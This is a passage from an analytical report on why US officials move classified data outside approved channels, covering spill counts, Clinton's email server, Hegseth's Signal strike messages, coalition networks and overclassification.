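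The number of reported spills also depends on how many the organization detects. Suppose people take 20,000 high-to-low shortcuts in a year, 0.5 percent of them cause a spill, and security staff detect a fifth of the spills. There are then 100 spills and 20 reports. The next year the organization installs a better guard and better scanning software. Shortcuts fall to 15,000 and spills to 75, but staff now detect 40 percent of them and file 30 reports. Reports have risen by half even though there were a quarter fewer spills. The 2008 Navy report described its incidents as "rising", but the published figures can't show whether sailors had become more careless or security staff had become better at detecting spills.

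A spill count is also hard to interpret without the number of lawful transfers. Suppose two commands each report 50 spills in a year. The first made 100,000 lawful high-to-low transfers, or one spill for every 2,000. The second made 10,000, or one spill for every 200. The second command's rate is ten times higher, so it deserves attention first.

The rate can also mislead, because the count of lawful transfers leaves out data that people move through shortcuts. If a command's guard became so slow that staff stopped using it, lawful transfers might fall from 100,000 to 10,000 while spills stayed at 50. The rate would then rise tenfold with no increase in spills. That rise would still be a useful warning, provided somebody checked whether the need to move data had also fallen.

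To use spillage as an indicator of friction, an organization would need to record each unit's lawful high-to-low transfers. For every spill, it would also need to record whether the data had gone through the approved route, how staff discovered the spill, and what delay the person responsible faced or expected. The best test would compare spills from shortcuts before and after a unit joined a shared transfer service, keeping the definition of a spill and the scanning software the same. Small units would need several years of data, because with an average of 50 spills a year, chance alone could move the total from about 36 to 64.

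Much of this information probably exists already. DISA's shared service can count each customer's files. Air Force security offices keep running totals of infractions and violations for each fiscal year and submit them on request. The Department of Defense has a department-wide system for reports of serious security incidents. Reports of less serious incidents stay in each component's files, where inspectors can retrieve them.

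No military organization appears to publish a regular count of spills, let alone publish it alongside the number of lawful transfers. The Committee on National Security Systems requires agencies to protect information about a spill from disclosure. This is sensible while copies remain uncontained, because an announcement would help an adversary find them. That is a much weaker reason to withhold annual totals, which would not reveal where any particular file is.

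## Officials on personal email and Signal

Spill reports rarely record whether the person responsible had an approved way to send the information, but investigators did look into this for two cabinet members. Hillary Clinton used a private server for her official email while she was secretary of state. In March 2025, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, typed the times of planned airstrikes into a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app that DefenseScoop describes as "encrypted but unclassified".

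Cabinet members face much less transfer friction than a logistics officer waiting for a reviewer, because their staff can install equipment for them and pass on messages at any hour. If they still go around the approved route, friction is probably not the only cause.

### What Clinton used and what she could have used

Clinton had a personal email system as a senator and during her 2008 presidential campaign. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Secretary* (2016), she kept using personal email throughout her term as Secretary of State, from January 2009 to February 2013, mostly on mobile devices. The account was on a server in her New York home, and she never used a department account.

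OpenNet was the approved system for unclassified email, and staff could reach it from outside the office through a remote-access program. But in June 2011 a former director of policy planning wrote to Clinton that the department's technology was "so antiquated that NO ONE uses a State-issued laptop", and that even high officials used home email to get their work done. Under her successor, John Kerry, 11 of the 30 staff who answered a questionnaire had used personal accounts or devices for official business, usually because their connection failed while they were traveling.

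Clinton could not take her BlackBerry into her secure office suite. In January 2009 her chief of staff discussed with officials putting a separate internet computer on her desk so she could read her email there. In August 2011, when her BlackBerry was malfunctioning, officials proposed a department BlackBerry with a department account, and noted that its email would be subject to public-records requests. Her deputy chief of staff replied that carrying two devices "doesn't make a whole lot of sense". The inspector general found no evidence that she got a department device or address afterwards.

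Clinton could therefore have had approved email on a phone from August 2011 at the latest. Like her own phone, it would not have been approved for classified information. For classified subjects she had secure telephones and the department's classified systems, which she could mostly use only in particular rooms.

### The classified information in her email

In July 2016 FBI director James Comey announced that 110 of the roughly 30,000 emails Clinton had returned to the State Department contained information that was classified when it was sent. The 110 emails belonged to 52 chains. Eight chains contained Top Secret information, 36 Secret and eight Confidential. Agencies classified about 2,000 other emails after they were sent. Comey called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless", but he said the FBI had no clear evidence that they intended to break the law, and he recommended against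 charges.

The private server did not cause these spills, since a Secret sentence in an unclassified email would have been a spill on OpenNet too. The server made the information harder for the department to protect and retrieve, but it doesn't explain why diplomats were writing about classified matters on unclassified email.

Transfer friction explains some of that. In June 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the emails under investigation concerned planned CIA drone strikes. Diplomats had little time to object to a strike, and some were away from a secure computer, so they wrote in vague terms on the system they could reach. An official who has an hour to respond but is two hours from a classified terminal can't use the approved route.

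The State Department's security bureau finished a longer review in September 2019. It counted 588 violations and held 38 current or former employees responsible for 91. It found no individual culpable for the other 497, or about 85 percent. It also found "no persuasive evidence of systemic, deliberate mishandling of classified information", but described some cases in which staff had put classified information on an unclassified system for expedience. It did not count those cases, so the review supports friction as a cause but does not show how much friction contributed.

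### Why Clinton kept the server

Clinton said in March 2015 that she had wanted to carry only one device. This is plausible, since a second phone is a nuisance, but it isn't transfer friction, because she could have used a department account for unclassified mail without moving anything between security domains. Habit is another plausible reason, since she had used a personal system for years before she took office. Her representatives told the department in 2014 that she had based her practice on Colin Powell's. As secretary, Powell had used a personal account on a laptop in his office, when the department had fewer rules about outside systems.

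There is some evidence that Clinton also wanted to keep her email out of other people's reach. In November 2010 her deputy chief of staff suggested a department account, because her messages were not reaching some colleagues. She was willing to have a separate address or device but wrote that she did not want "any risk of the personal being accessible". Her wording suggests that she was worried about private correspondence rather than official business. But because she used one account for both, the department could not search her official email without her help.

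The approved way of keeping records was also laborious. Clinton's office had declined to use a 2009 system that saved emails electronically, partly because it feared that too many people could read sensitive messages. The only compliant method left was to print and file each email that counted as a record. *Office of the Secretary* (2017), a notice in the journal *American Archivist*, interprets the inspector general's report as criticizing archival practice more than senior management. That interpretation is too generous to Clinton, since printing was her staff's job and she could have asked them to do it.

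Hillary Clinton gave the State Department 55,000 printed pages of emails in December 2014, almost two years after she left office. The set lacked emails from her first months as secretary, and the Department of Defense separately supplied 19 emails she had exchanged with General David Petraeus. The State Department's inspector general concluded that she had not complied with the department's records policies, but agreed with the National Archives that handing over the emails, though late, mitigated the failure.

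Clinton and her opponents both made claims that these findings don't support. She said in 2015 that she had not emailed any classified material, which the FBI's count contradicts. Her defenders argued that the rules allowed personal email. No law or regulation banned it, but department policy had required staff since 2005 to do normal daily work on authorized systems, and the inspector general found no evidence that she had asked for approval. Some opponents said she had deliberately exposed secrets, but neither the FBI nor the 2019 review found that she had.

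### The strike times in the Signal chat

On the evening of March 14, 2025, the head of U.S. Central Command sent Hegseth's office an email over SIPRNet, marked Secret, with the plan for the next day's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. At 11:44 the next morning, Hegseth typed part of the plan into a Signal chat on his personal phone. His message gave times for two waves of F-18 jets, for drone strikes and for the first Tomahawk missiles. The first jets were due to take off 31 minutes later, and the first strike was due in two hours. The chat had 19 members, including the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added by mistake.

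This was a high-to-low transfer by retyping, with no filter and no second reader. Hegseth was unusual in having the authority to decide what the department classifies. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) accepted that he had it but still found that he had broken the department's messaging instruction, DoDI 8170.01, which prohibits sending nonpublic information through unapproved apps. It also found that he had created a risk to the mission and to US pilots.

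He had good alternatives. He was in a temporary secure room at his home with two aides, one of them a communicator. The communicator's team always has someone on duty to connect the secretary to senior officials anywhere, by voice or text, on classified or unclassified systems. The inspector general concluded that the secretary could have used the equipment in the room to give the other officials the details they needed. Those officials also had classified email. A day earlier, Waltz had told members of the same chat to look for their tasks in their "high side inboxes", meaning their accounts on classified networks.

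The secure systems were still worse than Signal at reaching a scattered group quickly. A classified message reaches people only when they are at a secure terminal or near an aide who has one, and Vice President JD Vance had told the chat on March 14 that he was out for the day in Michigan. Signal reached everyone's phone at once, whichever agency they worked for. If the communicator had needed five minutes to reach each of the 17 other officials, the calls would have taken 85 minutes, and the first jets would have been in the air before the last call ended. The inspector general did not report how long secure calls would have taken, or whether a secure group message could have reached everyone.

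Friction may explain why these officials used Signal at all, but it is a poor explanation for the launch times, which Hegseth did not need to send. He said he wanted to give the group "a heads up on the timeline" because its members would soon be notifying partner nations and speaking to the press. He also said that the White House and other principals had received a similar detailed briefing through official channels. He could have written that the operation was on schedule and that the details were in their classified inboxes. That would still have broken the messaging rule, but it would have revealed much less to an adversary.

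### Habit, disappearing messages and the department's reply

Eight officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that Hegseth had used Signal on his personal phone for official business beyond the one urgent update. Participants used the chats to arrange meetings, answer the press and assign tasks to staff. One chat, "Defense Team Huddle", included people from outside the department. An official said that Hegseth had posted the strike plans there too, but the inspector general could not confirm this because Hegseth would not hand over his phone. The routine messages could have gone by department email, so convenience and habit explain them better than friction does.

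Phones are banned from Hegseth's Pentagon suite, so in February 2025 his communications team left his phone outside and ran cables from it to a keyboard, mouse and monitor at his desk. Clinton's aides had tried to solve the same problem in 2009. Hegseth said he wanted the connection for non-official messages and that it complied with security rules, but the inspector general could not determine whether it did. Officials removed it by late April.

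The chat also left an incomplete record. Federal law requires an official who uses an unofficial account to forward a complete copy of any record to an official account within 20 days. A member other than Hegseth had set the chat to delete messages after one week, so Hegseth's 11:44 strike message would have disappeared on March 22, two days before The Atlantic revealed the chat. The department took screenshots of his phone on March 27, but the message was gone by then, and the inspector general had to rely partly on the magazine's transcript.

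The department's lawyers replied that the screenshots fell within the 20 days, that Hegseth had been busy with travel and meetings, and that he had not set the timer. They also pointed out that the magazine's transcript lacked at least one message that was on his phone. They were right about the date, since March 27 was 12 days after the strikes. But the law requires a complete copy, and the department no longer had one. Nothing in the inspector general's report shows that Hegseth chose Signal to avoid keeping records. The timer would have been convenient whether he had that aim or had never thought about records.

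The inspector general's report found that Hegseth's actions did not comply with policy, though his spokesman called it a "TOTAL exoneration" (Defense One, 2025). *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025) leads with the finding of noncompliance. Critics also go too far if they treat the report as proof of a crime, because the inspector general did not try to determine whether anyone had broken criminal law.

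It is less clear whether the information was still classified. Hegseth said he had decided that the details either were not classified or could safely be declassified. The department's manual requires staff to mark information as declassified before they handle it as unclassified, and a Central Command official said in April that they knew of no request to declassify the emails. The inspector general reported these facts but did not rule that the declassification was invalid. Hegseth's argument that he had included only actions "readily apparent to any observer in the area" is weak, because no observer could have seen jets that had not yet taken off.

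### Unapproved messaging elsewhere in the department

On the same day, the DoD Office of Inspector General published a second report, which summarizes seven of the office's investigations from 2021 to 2024. Parts of the report are redacted, but it gives reasons for the behavior in five of the seven investigations.

| Year and setting | What staff did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, pandemic telework | Used unauthorized video apps and their own laptops and phones | Some offices had not prepared for everyone to work from home |
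| 2021, Defense Digital Service | The director regularly used an unauthorized app and condoned its use | Four of 11 subordinates described a perception that it was meant to avoid records rules |
| 2022, five regional commands | Had trouble communicating with foreign partners by approved means | The department's tools did not meet all their needs |
| 2023, department phones | Used unapproved messaging apps for official business | There was no comprehensive policy, and training was inadequate |
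| 2024, arms shipments through Romania | Sent mission information from personal devices | The Air Force had supplied neither the right equipment nor guidance on classification |

Tools were missing or inadequate in three of the five investigated cases. The Romanian case is the clearest, because airmen had to coordinate weapons deliveries to Ukraine but lacked the equipment to do so through approved channels. The inspector general recommended giving them the equipment, and the Air Force has since satisfied that recommendation. Friction therefore seems to matter more for ordinary staff than for cabinet members. Five cases are a small sample, though, and the inspector general did not choose them at random.

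The department's chief information office conceded that the current system does not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners, and that only a small number of devices for senior leaders can handle more than one security domain. It also acknowledged confusion over who may approve exceptions to the messaging rules. DoDI 8170.01 allows personal accounts in an emergency or for another critical mission need, if official systems are unavailable, impractical or unreliable and the use serves the government. The department revised the instruction on March 12, 2025, three days before the strikes, but left out a 2023 procedure that required the chief information security officer's approval for exceptions. An official reading the new version could reasonably have thought that a component head could grant an exception.

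More training may not help much. In an earlier survey, 96 percent of the components that responded said their leaders and staff knew about the risks of sharing information on outside apps and had been trained on those risks. The department's intelligence and security office concluded that the problem was compliance, not awareness. The survey only partly supports that conclusion, because the components vouched for their own people and nobody tested what those people knew.

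### Enforcement against senior people

Junior staff can't easily enforce a rule against the person they work for. Nextgov's *State IG* (2016) reported that some State Department records officials were "not comfortable" asking an incoming secretary and top aides to print and file their email. In late 2010, two staff members who supported Clinton's office raised concerns about her personal email account. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General, their director told them never to speak of it again.

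The department was stricter with an ambassador than with two secretaries of state. The inspector general identified three officials who had relied exclusively on outside systems for their daily work: Powell, Clinton and a former ambassador to Kenya. The department began disciplinary proceedings against the ambassador, who also faced other complaints and resigned before any penalty was imposed. It took no such step against either secretary while they were in office. The inspector general warned that the three cases differed significantly, but the difference in rank also seems relevant.

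The inspector general's report on Hegseth's Signal chat made only one recommendation, that Central Command check how it marks individual paragraphs in classified emails. The command replied with evidence of its existing training, and the inspector general closed the matter. The report made no recommendation about Hegseth himself because the inspector general regarded his conduct as one instance of a department-wide problem. The companion report addressed that problem by recommending better training for senior officials. The problem may be department-wide, but individual officials should still face consequences for their part in it.

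Senior people can also approve their own exceptions. An audit of the Defense Digital Service, a small technology team at the Pentagon, found that the service's leaders and other officials had waived the requirements of seven cybersecurity policies without approval from the offices that issued them (Defense One, 2024). One waiver allowed a text-messaging app for official discussions. A separate inspector general's report in June 2021 found that the service's director at the time had violated policy by using Signal and encouraging others to use it. A 2022 research project for the Defense Department on unauthorized disclosures described managers who believed they "outrank" the need for training and would never face consequences.

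This evidence doesn't prove that the department punishes junior staff more often for the same conduct, since nobody has published penalties for unapproved messaging by rank. A sergeant who arranges a shift on Signal will almost never be investigated. Senior officials are more likely to face scrutiny because Congress and reporters watch them, but the known cases suggest that little happens to them afterwards.

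### Official advice on encrypted apps, and TeleMessage

Hegseth's colleagues had also received some official encouragement to use Signal. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted apps and named Signal as an example. Only the participants' devices can decrypt messages sent this way, so a hacker inside a telephone company can't read them. CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators in March 2025 that his agency had installed Signal on his work computer.

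CISA recommended a safer replacement for ordinary calls and texts. It did not approve Signal for classified information or override the Department of Defense's ban. Encryption also doesn't protect a chat if somebody adds a journalist to it, or if an attacker tricks a user into linking another device to the account. In February 2025, the NSA warned its staff about attacks on Signal users. Still, an official who had read CISA's advice could easily have thought Signal was the careful choice, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that some staff used outside apps because they seemed secure.

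Some officials tried to fix the records problem by using a modified version of Signal, made by TeleMessage, that saved a copy of each message to an archive. A photographer photographed Waltz using what appeared to be this app at a cabinet meeting on April 30, 2025. Within days, 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage's systems and taken the contents of some customers' messages, along with government officials' contact details. The hacker did not obtain Waltz's messages, according to the same report. TeleMessage's parent company suspended the service, and CISA added the TeleMessage flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

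TeleMessage's archive undid much of the protection that made Signal attractive. To read ordinary Signal messages, an attacker has to get into someone's phone or into the chat. TeleMessage's app also sent a copy to a server that held messages from many customers, and an intruder could read some of them. An agency can keep records more safely, for example by encrypting each copy so that only the agency can open it. But any archive is another target, so the agency has to test it as carefully as the messaging app.

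The inspector general mainly proposed that the department supply its own tool. It would work on approved phones and with people outside the department, support group conversations, handle both classified and unclassified information, keep records and be easy to use. Such a tool would address the friction directly, but no single device is likely to do all of this soon, because the department's existing phones for several security domains are scarce and need to perform better.

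The inspector general also recommended that the department find out how many people use unapproved apps. The intelligence and security office refused, citing privacy and the limits of its authority, and offered instead to add two questions to a survey tentatively planned for 2027. One would ask leaders and supervisors whether they know if their staff use unapproved apps for official business, with a note telling them not to ask their staff. The inspector general requested further comments by January 2, 2026, and the recommendation is still listed as open.

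## Sharing across a coalition

In an operation, the department must share data with mission partners, which are allies, agencies and organizations outside it. The inspector general found that five regional commands had trouble exchanging even unclassified messages with foreign partners by approved means. Classified information is even harder to share. The United States might show a Secret document to Britain but not to France, even if officers from both countries hold Secret clearances.

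Networks can be ranked by classification level, but not by which countries may use them. If the United States shares one Secret network with Britain and another with France, neither network is higher. Moving a file in either direction may show it to a country that was not meant to see it, so somebody has to check for disclosure both ways. A transfer from SIPRNet to either network is in practice a high-to-low transfer, although all three are Secret, because foreigners can read the destination network.

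### How the number of groups grows

Suppose the United States has Britain, France and Japan as partners. It may want to share a document with any one of them, any two, or all three. That makes seven possible groups, and under the usual approach each group that needs to see the same data must have its own security domain.

Each of n partners is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. One has no partners and covers US-only data, which SIPRNet already carries, leaving 2ⁿ − 1 groups that include at least one partner.

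| Partners | One-partner networks | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 45 | 45 | About 35 trillion |

Nobody would build 1,023 networks, so most groups of partners never get their own. Suppose the United States wants to share a patrol plan with Britain and France, but the only network that includes both also includes Japan. Its staff can use that network if they first remove whatever Japan may not see, which may be the useful part. Or they can put one copy on a network shared only with Britain and another on a network shared only with France. They then have to update both copies, and the British and French officers can't see each other's comments unless an American passes them on.

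As a coalition grows, passing on messages by hand takes more people than a headquarters can spare. Suppose five partners each share a separate network with the United States, and each sends six messages an hour that the other four need. The Americans have to make 120 copies an hour. At two minutes a copy, that is four hours of typing for every hour of operations. With ten partners, each sending six messages that the other nine need, it is 540 copies and 18 hours of typing.

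### Why allies can't share one ordinary network

Mannix explains why it is unsafe to put every partner on one network and use passwords and folder permissions to keep their data apart. In Mannix's example, Israel and Saudi Arabia both connect to the same Windows-based network as the United States. Each might then be able to reach data that the United States had shared only with the other, and neither would be likely to accept that. The United States would also be exposing its own files marked NOFORN, which no foreign national may see.

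Windows cannot enforce a label such as "releasable to Israel", just as it cannot enforce "Secret". A program generally runs with its user's permissions, so an intruder who takes over Word, for example, may be able to reach much more than the open document. Mannix takes this point from a 2003 description of Windows, and later versions are probably harder to break into. But the network's owner would still need every folder permission to be right, and a single mistake could show one country's secrets to another.

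A multilevel system that enforces labels could hold both Israel's and Saudi Arabia's data. Mannix notes that it would need more precise protection than separate networks do, because all the data would be in one domain. Separate networks cost more to run, but with them each country can understand why the other can't read its files.

### Afghanistan before and after a common network

The United States dealt with this problem partly through the Combined Enterprise Regional Information Exchange System (CENTRIXS), a family of separate networks for different sets of partners. The version for Afghanistan was CENTRIXS-ISAF, named after the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led coalition there.

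According to Koelsch, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, added coalition interoperability to a short list of urgent needs for command systems. A 2004 software release gave those systems much better common data formats but no means of moving the data to partners' networks. By mid-2006 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan were largely satisfied with how they controlled their own forces, but they wanted quicker ways to exchange intelligence and plans with partners.

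The coalition in Afghanistan built a common network, the Afghan Mission Network. *Coalition Network Reports for Duty*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, dates the network's first working version to October 23, 2009, eight years into the war. The article attributes much of the commander's difficulty in getting current information to the lack of a single classified coalition network.

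The designers used the coalition's Secret network as the core and let countries keep their own equipment by connecting their national systems to it. The United States connected through CENTRIXS-ISAF and Britain through OVERTASK. The plan also included systems from Canada, France, Germany and Italy. A British officer could therefore work on a British system and exchange data with an American on an American one. NATO has a standard design for such connections, the information exchange gateway, which translates between the two sides' formats and checks that only the intended information crosses. Some versions include a guard.

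In March 2011 the American Forces Press Service (2011) reported that the network let the United States and 45 partners link up and share mission data they had previously kept on their own secure networks. The network was not due to reach full capability until that summer, more than a year and a half after it first went into service.

The main benefit for users was that commanders could mix troops from different countries in small units. AFCEA's *Combat Communicators Bust Paradigms* describes the need as mixing forces "down to the company level", usually 100 to 200 soldiers. If an American company served under another country's headquarters, both could now use the same classified picture of the battlefield. With separate national networks, somebody would have had to relay it. These accounts come from the military's own press service and a professional association, and neither gives message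 times from before and after the change.

Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network* quotes Rear Admiral David Simpson, then vice director of DISA, as saying that the military didn't want to enter another crisis and wait eight years.

### What one shared network left undone

The Afghan Mission Network served only one of about 35 trillion possible groups of coalition members, the one that included everyone. This was the most useful group, because a patrol's position or a warning about a roadside bomb should reach all the troops nearby. But a report that the United States would show only to Britain had to stay on a smaller network.

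American staff therefore kept their other computers. The table sorts the networks that Koelsch listed in 2013 for coalition staff in Afghanistan and for defense intelligence staff.

| Level | American networks | Allied or shared networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | NIPRNet | None listed |
| Secret | SIPRNet; ClassNet (State Department) | Afghan Mission Network; CENTRIXS-ISAF; OVERTASK (Britain) |
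| Top Secret intelligence | JWICS; HOCNet (Defense Intelligence Agency); NSANet (NSA); GWAN (National Reconnaissance Office) | STONE GHOST (United States, Australia, Canada and Britain) |

Probably few people needed all 11 networks, and Koelsch listed the intelligence networks only as examples. But seven of the 11 were purely American, so although allies add to the number of networks, much of the pile under a desk in Afghanistan would have been there without them. Koelsch also thought that in 2013, well after the common network was due to be complete, commanders still could not exchange information with coalition partners as they needed to. He may have been judging the network by a higher standard than its builders did, since he wanted data to move automatically between command systems.

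Joining networks also creates risks, because one country's infected laptop can spread malware to the others, and no single commander can order every country to clean its computers. AFCEA reports that when the Conficker worm spread through several partners' networks in the region, a Colonel McMorries discovered how little the partners had discussed running them.

McMorries also had to consider whether Afghan forces should join the mission network. Admitting them would have let them see the same picture as the troops fighting beside them, but it would also have shown coalition plans to a new army that was probably easier for the Taliban to infiltrate. He advised deciding such questions early and sticking to the decision. He thought networking was easy as long as everyone agreed on procedures, but that agreement is hard to get among 46 countries.

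### Workarounds between allies

Several of the workarounds described earlier involved foreign partners: the Italian liaison officer's retyped fire missions, the discs that Manning's colleagues burned for Iraqi officers, and the airmen's messages about arms shipments through Romania.

These cases show what people do when partners lack a common system, but there are too few to show how often they do it. Public documents seem to contain almost nothing on liaison officers carrying classified files between allied headquarters, and little on allied staffs using commercial apps for classified matters rather than to arrange meetings or deliveries. Some of this surely happens, since every coalition officer owns a phone and the same apps work in every army.

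Conversations with liaison officers are also hard to categorize as workarounds, because passing information between headquarters is a liaison officer's job. An American officer who tells a British liaison officer the time of an attack may be using the designed route, provided the information is releasable to Britain. If it isn't, the conversation is a violation, but it leaves no file on any network, so it will never appear in a spillage report. Counts of incidents between allies are probably even less complete than counts inside the department.

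### The Mission Partner Environment

The Afghan network was built for one war. Serena, Porche and colleagues (2014) concluded in the RAND study *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* that the United States would probably need a common mission network in every region where it conducts coalition operations. They also recommended that the Army keep a permanent capacity to test coalition equipment, so that the work would not have to start again in each new crisis.

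The department calls the successor the Mission Partner Environment, a framework for giving the United States and its partners one digital workspace for sharing intelligence and planning operations. In February 2015 the deputy commanders of five combatant commands signed a joint memo urgently requesting it. They wanted the department to complete the initial deployment by the end of fiscal year 2016.

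In July 2016, with less than three months left, the department's documents were inconsistent about whether the Mission Partner Environment was part of the Joint Information Environment, a much larger plan to consolidate the department's networks. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Massive IT Consolidation Plan Is In Trouble* (2016) describes a GAO audit of the larger plan. Officials had included the Mission Partner Environment in briefings to GAO and congressional staff, but it was not in the implementation strategy. GAO's criticism was of the larger plan and doesn't show that the coalition program was late or over budget. But auditors can't easily measure the cost of a plan when documents differ on what it includes.

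Responsibility for the program also moved from DISA to the Air Force in fiscal 2019, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Partner Environments*, a budget document for that year. The Air Force planned to spend $10.1 million on research and development in 2019 and between $8.6 million and $10.6 million in each of the next four years, or about $48 million in all. This doesn't include the cost of running the existing networks, and the document gives no total cost, describing it only as continuing. By June 2026 DISA was responsible again, according to AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking*.

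No public audit appears to give the program's full cost, the length of its delays or the number of partner networks still in use. The best available count comes from an official's remark about one Hawaiian island. DefenseScoop's *DISA testing Mission Partner Environment capabilities in Indo-Pacific* (2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel David Courter of DISA, who said that the military could not continue to have 11 SIPRNets and five versions of CENTRIXS on Oahu. If each of these 16 networks connected directly to every other, there would be 120 connections to approve and maintain. Most of the networks were American, as in Koelsch's list.

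Officials' own accounts suggest that the Afghan lesson did not carry over very well. Jason Martin, who oversees DISA's acquisitions, told the conference AFCEA covered in June 2026 that he had seen many coalition networks "built, torn down", and he called the results "digital islands". In August 2025 another DISA official, John Hale, said the agency had provided cloud services to American users fairly well but had "missed the ball" on classified services for coalitions (Defense One's *DOD’s IT agency zooms in on secret cloud for strategic partners* (2025)).

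Martin cited the loss of three American F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait on March 1, 2026, as a reason for urgency. He said "we have to assume there was a communication problem", but the details were classified and the investigation was still under way. The incident shows how dangerous it can be for allies to share airspace, but it is not yet evidence that a better partner network would have saved the aircraft.

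### Labels instead of networks

DISA now plans to build a Coalition Information Environment, the underlying network for the Mission Partner Environment. The agency intends to protect each piece of data rather than give each group of countries its own network. Every file carries a label listing who may see it. When a user asks for a file, the system compares the label with the user's nationality, clearance and other attributes, and grants or refuses access.

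This would solve the arithmetic problem, because a label with one yes-or-no entry for each of ten partners can describe all 1,023 groups. Staff could share a file with Britain and France but not Japan by changing one entry, without requesting a new network. In a similar example Koelsch gave for a multilevel system, a British user looking at a shared map would see events released to Britain and those released to NATO, while a French user would see only the NATO events.

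The system still depends on people to write the labels. An author who adds a needless "no foreign nationals" marking shuts out every partner as effectively as a separate network would. Someone also has to keep the list of users current. Koelsch warned that if the department relied on roles alone, managing everyone's roles would be paralyzing. He preferred to base access on attributes such as clearance, which change less often than jobs.

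How much American data goes into the new environment will also matter. If most American data stays on SIPRNet, an American planner will still have to move each file across a boundary before any partner can see it, however the file is labeled. Sharing could then be slow even if the workspace itself works smoothly. If the department instead puts US-only data in the same environment, it will have to be very confident in the software that enforces the labels, for the reasons Mannix gives.

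### The Pacific trials of 2026

DISA chose the Pacific for the first deployment and started with artillery and missile fire, where delay matters most. It planned to demonstrate the Coalition Information Environment that autumn at an exercise called Olympus Fires, and it intends to extend the system to Europe afterward. A first usable release is due by January 2027. The program's head said users should not expect a single large system that takes five or six years to arrive. Avoiding such a long wait is sensible, given that the five deputy commanders had asked for an initial deployment by 2016.

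The Olympus Fires exercise has taken place, but the most detailed public account of it is about a contractor's product. *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces* (Harper, 2026) describes a kit of portable cloud hardware and software that General Dynamics Information Technology took to the exercise. The kit checks users' identities against labels on the data, and foreign partners can connect to its services from their own side. It also has an AI translation tool meant to handle military jargon and acronyms, which cause delays between allies that no guard can fix.

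Jason Myers, the company vice president in charge of the product, said customers had told him the exercise proved that it works. He also said AI tools had helped staff diagnose a video fault and restore service within minutes. He was announcing a product that the company had paid to develop and did not yet have fully on contract, so his account needs confirmation from someone who used the product. The kit still needs accreditation before wider use. If several commands buy different kits that don't follow common standards, they could end up replacing old isolated systems with new isolated systems.

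The Army has also reported progress. Williams (2026) wrote in late October, in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*, that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were moving closer to a single-screen data system. Such a system could end much of the retyping between screens, but only if it combines data from the different networks instead of showing them side by side, as an access system does.

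Field conditions will be a harder test than a well-connected headquarters. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command planned to assess new command systems with the Indonesian military and other partners during the Super Garuda Shield 2026 exercise, in extreme heat and humidity and with limited bandwidth. Limited bandwidth matters especially for a system that checks every request for data, because a unit may lose its link to the service that verifies identities. The system must then either refuse access or rely on permissions that may be out of date. If it refuses and the unit can't open its own fire plan, the unit will quickly find another way to share it.

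In November, the deputy commander of Indo-Pacific Command said that the old ways of connecting with partners were "simply no longer sufficient" (Williams, 2026, *The Pentagon's IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific*). Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which countries will be partners. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, expects a coalition's membership to change during a war, and wants a system that can add or drop a country without new hardware.

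Adding a country this way should be much faster than building it a network, though officials will still have to agree on what it may see. Hale complained that DISA was still struggling with policies written 20 years earlier, which new software doesn't change. Hale also said that some of today's partners "may not be our ally in six months". Removing a country is harder than adding one, because the system can stop its officers from opening new files but can't retrieve what they have already read or copied.

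## Overclassification and the demand for transfers

A file on SIPRNet can't go to NIPRNet while it is marked Secret, even if the marking is wrong. Overclassification means marking information at a higher level than the rules require, or classifying it when it should not be classified at all. Officials often blame it for poor information sharing, but it explains only part of the demand for transfers, because an unclassified file written on SIPRNet has to cross a boundary to reach NIPRNet even if its author marks it correctly.

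### How a document gets its level

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The level depends on the harm that disclosure could cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who decides usually records the decision in a security classification guide, which lists what staff must protect, at what level and for how long.

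Nearly all later classification is derivative, meaning that anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarizes classified information marks the new document to match the source or the classification guide. According to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), the Department of Defense had 1,059 officials with original classification authority in 2004, while more than 1.8 million people with clearances could classify derivatively. Less than 1 percent of the department's classification decisions in fiscal years 2000 to 2004 were original.

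Federal agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions and about 55.2 million derivative ones for fiscal 2016 (figures reproduced in Price, 2017, *National Archives*), or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio was about 840 the next year. Both ratios are rough because agencies counted in different ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, has published no government-wide counts since fiscal 2017 because the agencies' data was so poor.

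With so much copying, a marking can spread to information that never needed it. If a paragraph contains one Secret delivery date and four unclassified facts, its author must mark the whole paragraph Secret. A colleague who later copies one of those facts sees only the Secret marking and copies that too. The Department of Transportation's inspector general warned of this risk but found no instance of it there. The State Department's inspector general found a telegram whose author had copied the classification of an earlier telegram, although the new one contained nothing classified.

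Both findings appear in the *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general. The guides ought to prevent such mistakes, but Justice Department staff were not using them, and 15 of 75 people interviewed at the Department of Homeland Security had never used or seen one. In 2013, 55 percent of the Defense Department guides that its inspector general reviewed still cited an executive order that had been replaced.

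Software can also overclassify information. One Department of Energy email system stamped every message with the highest level the system could carry. The Defense Department's inspector general found that people often accepted their email tool's default marking without checking it, and was particularly concerned about routine messages on classified systems. A note about a meeting room could therefore be marked Secret only because somebody wrote it on SIPRNet.

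### Why people mark too high

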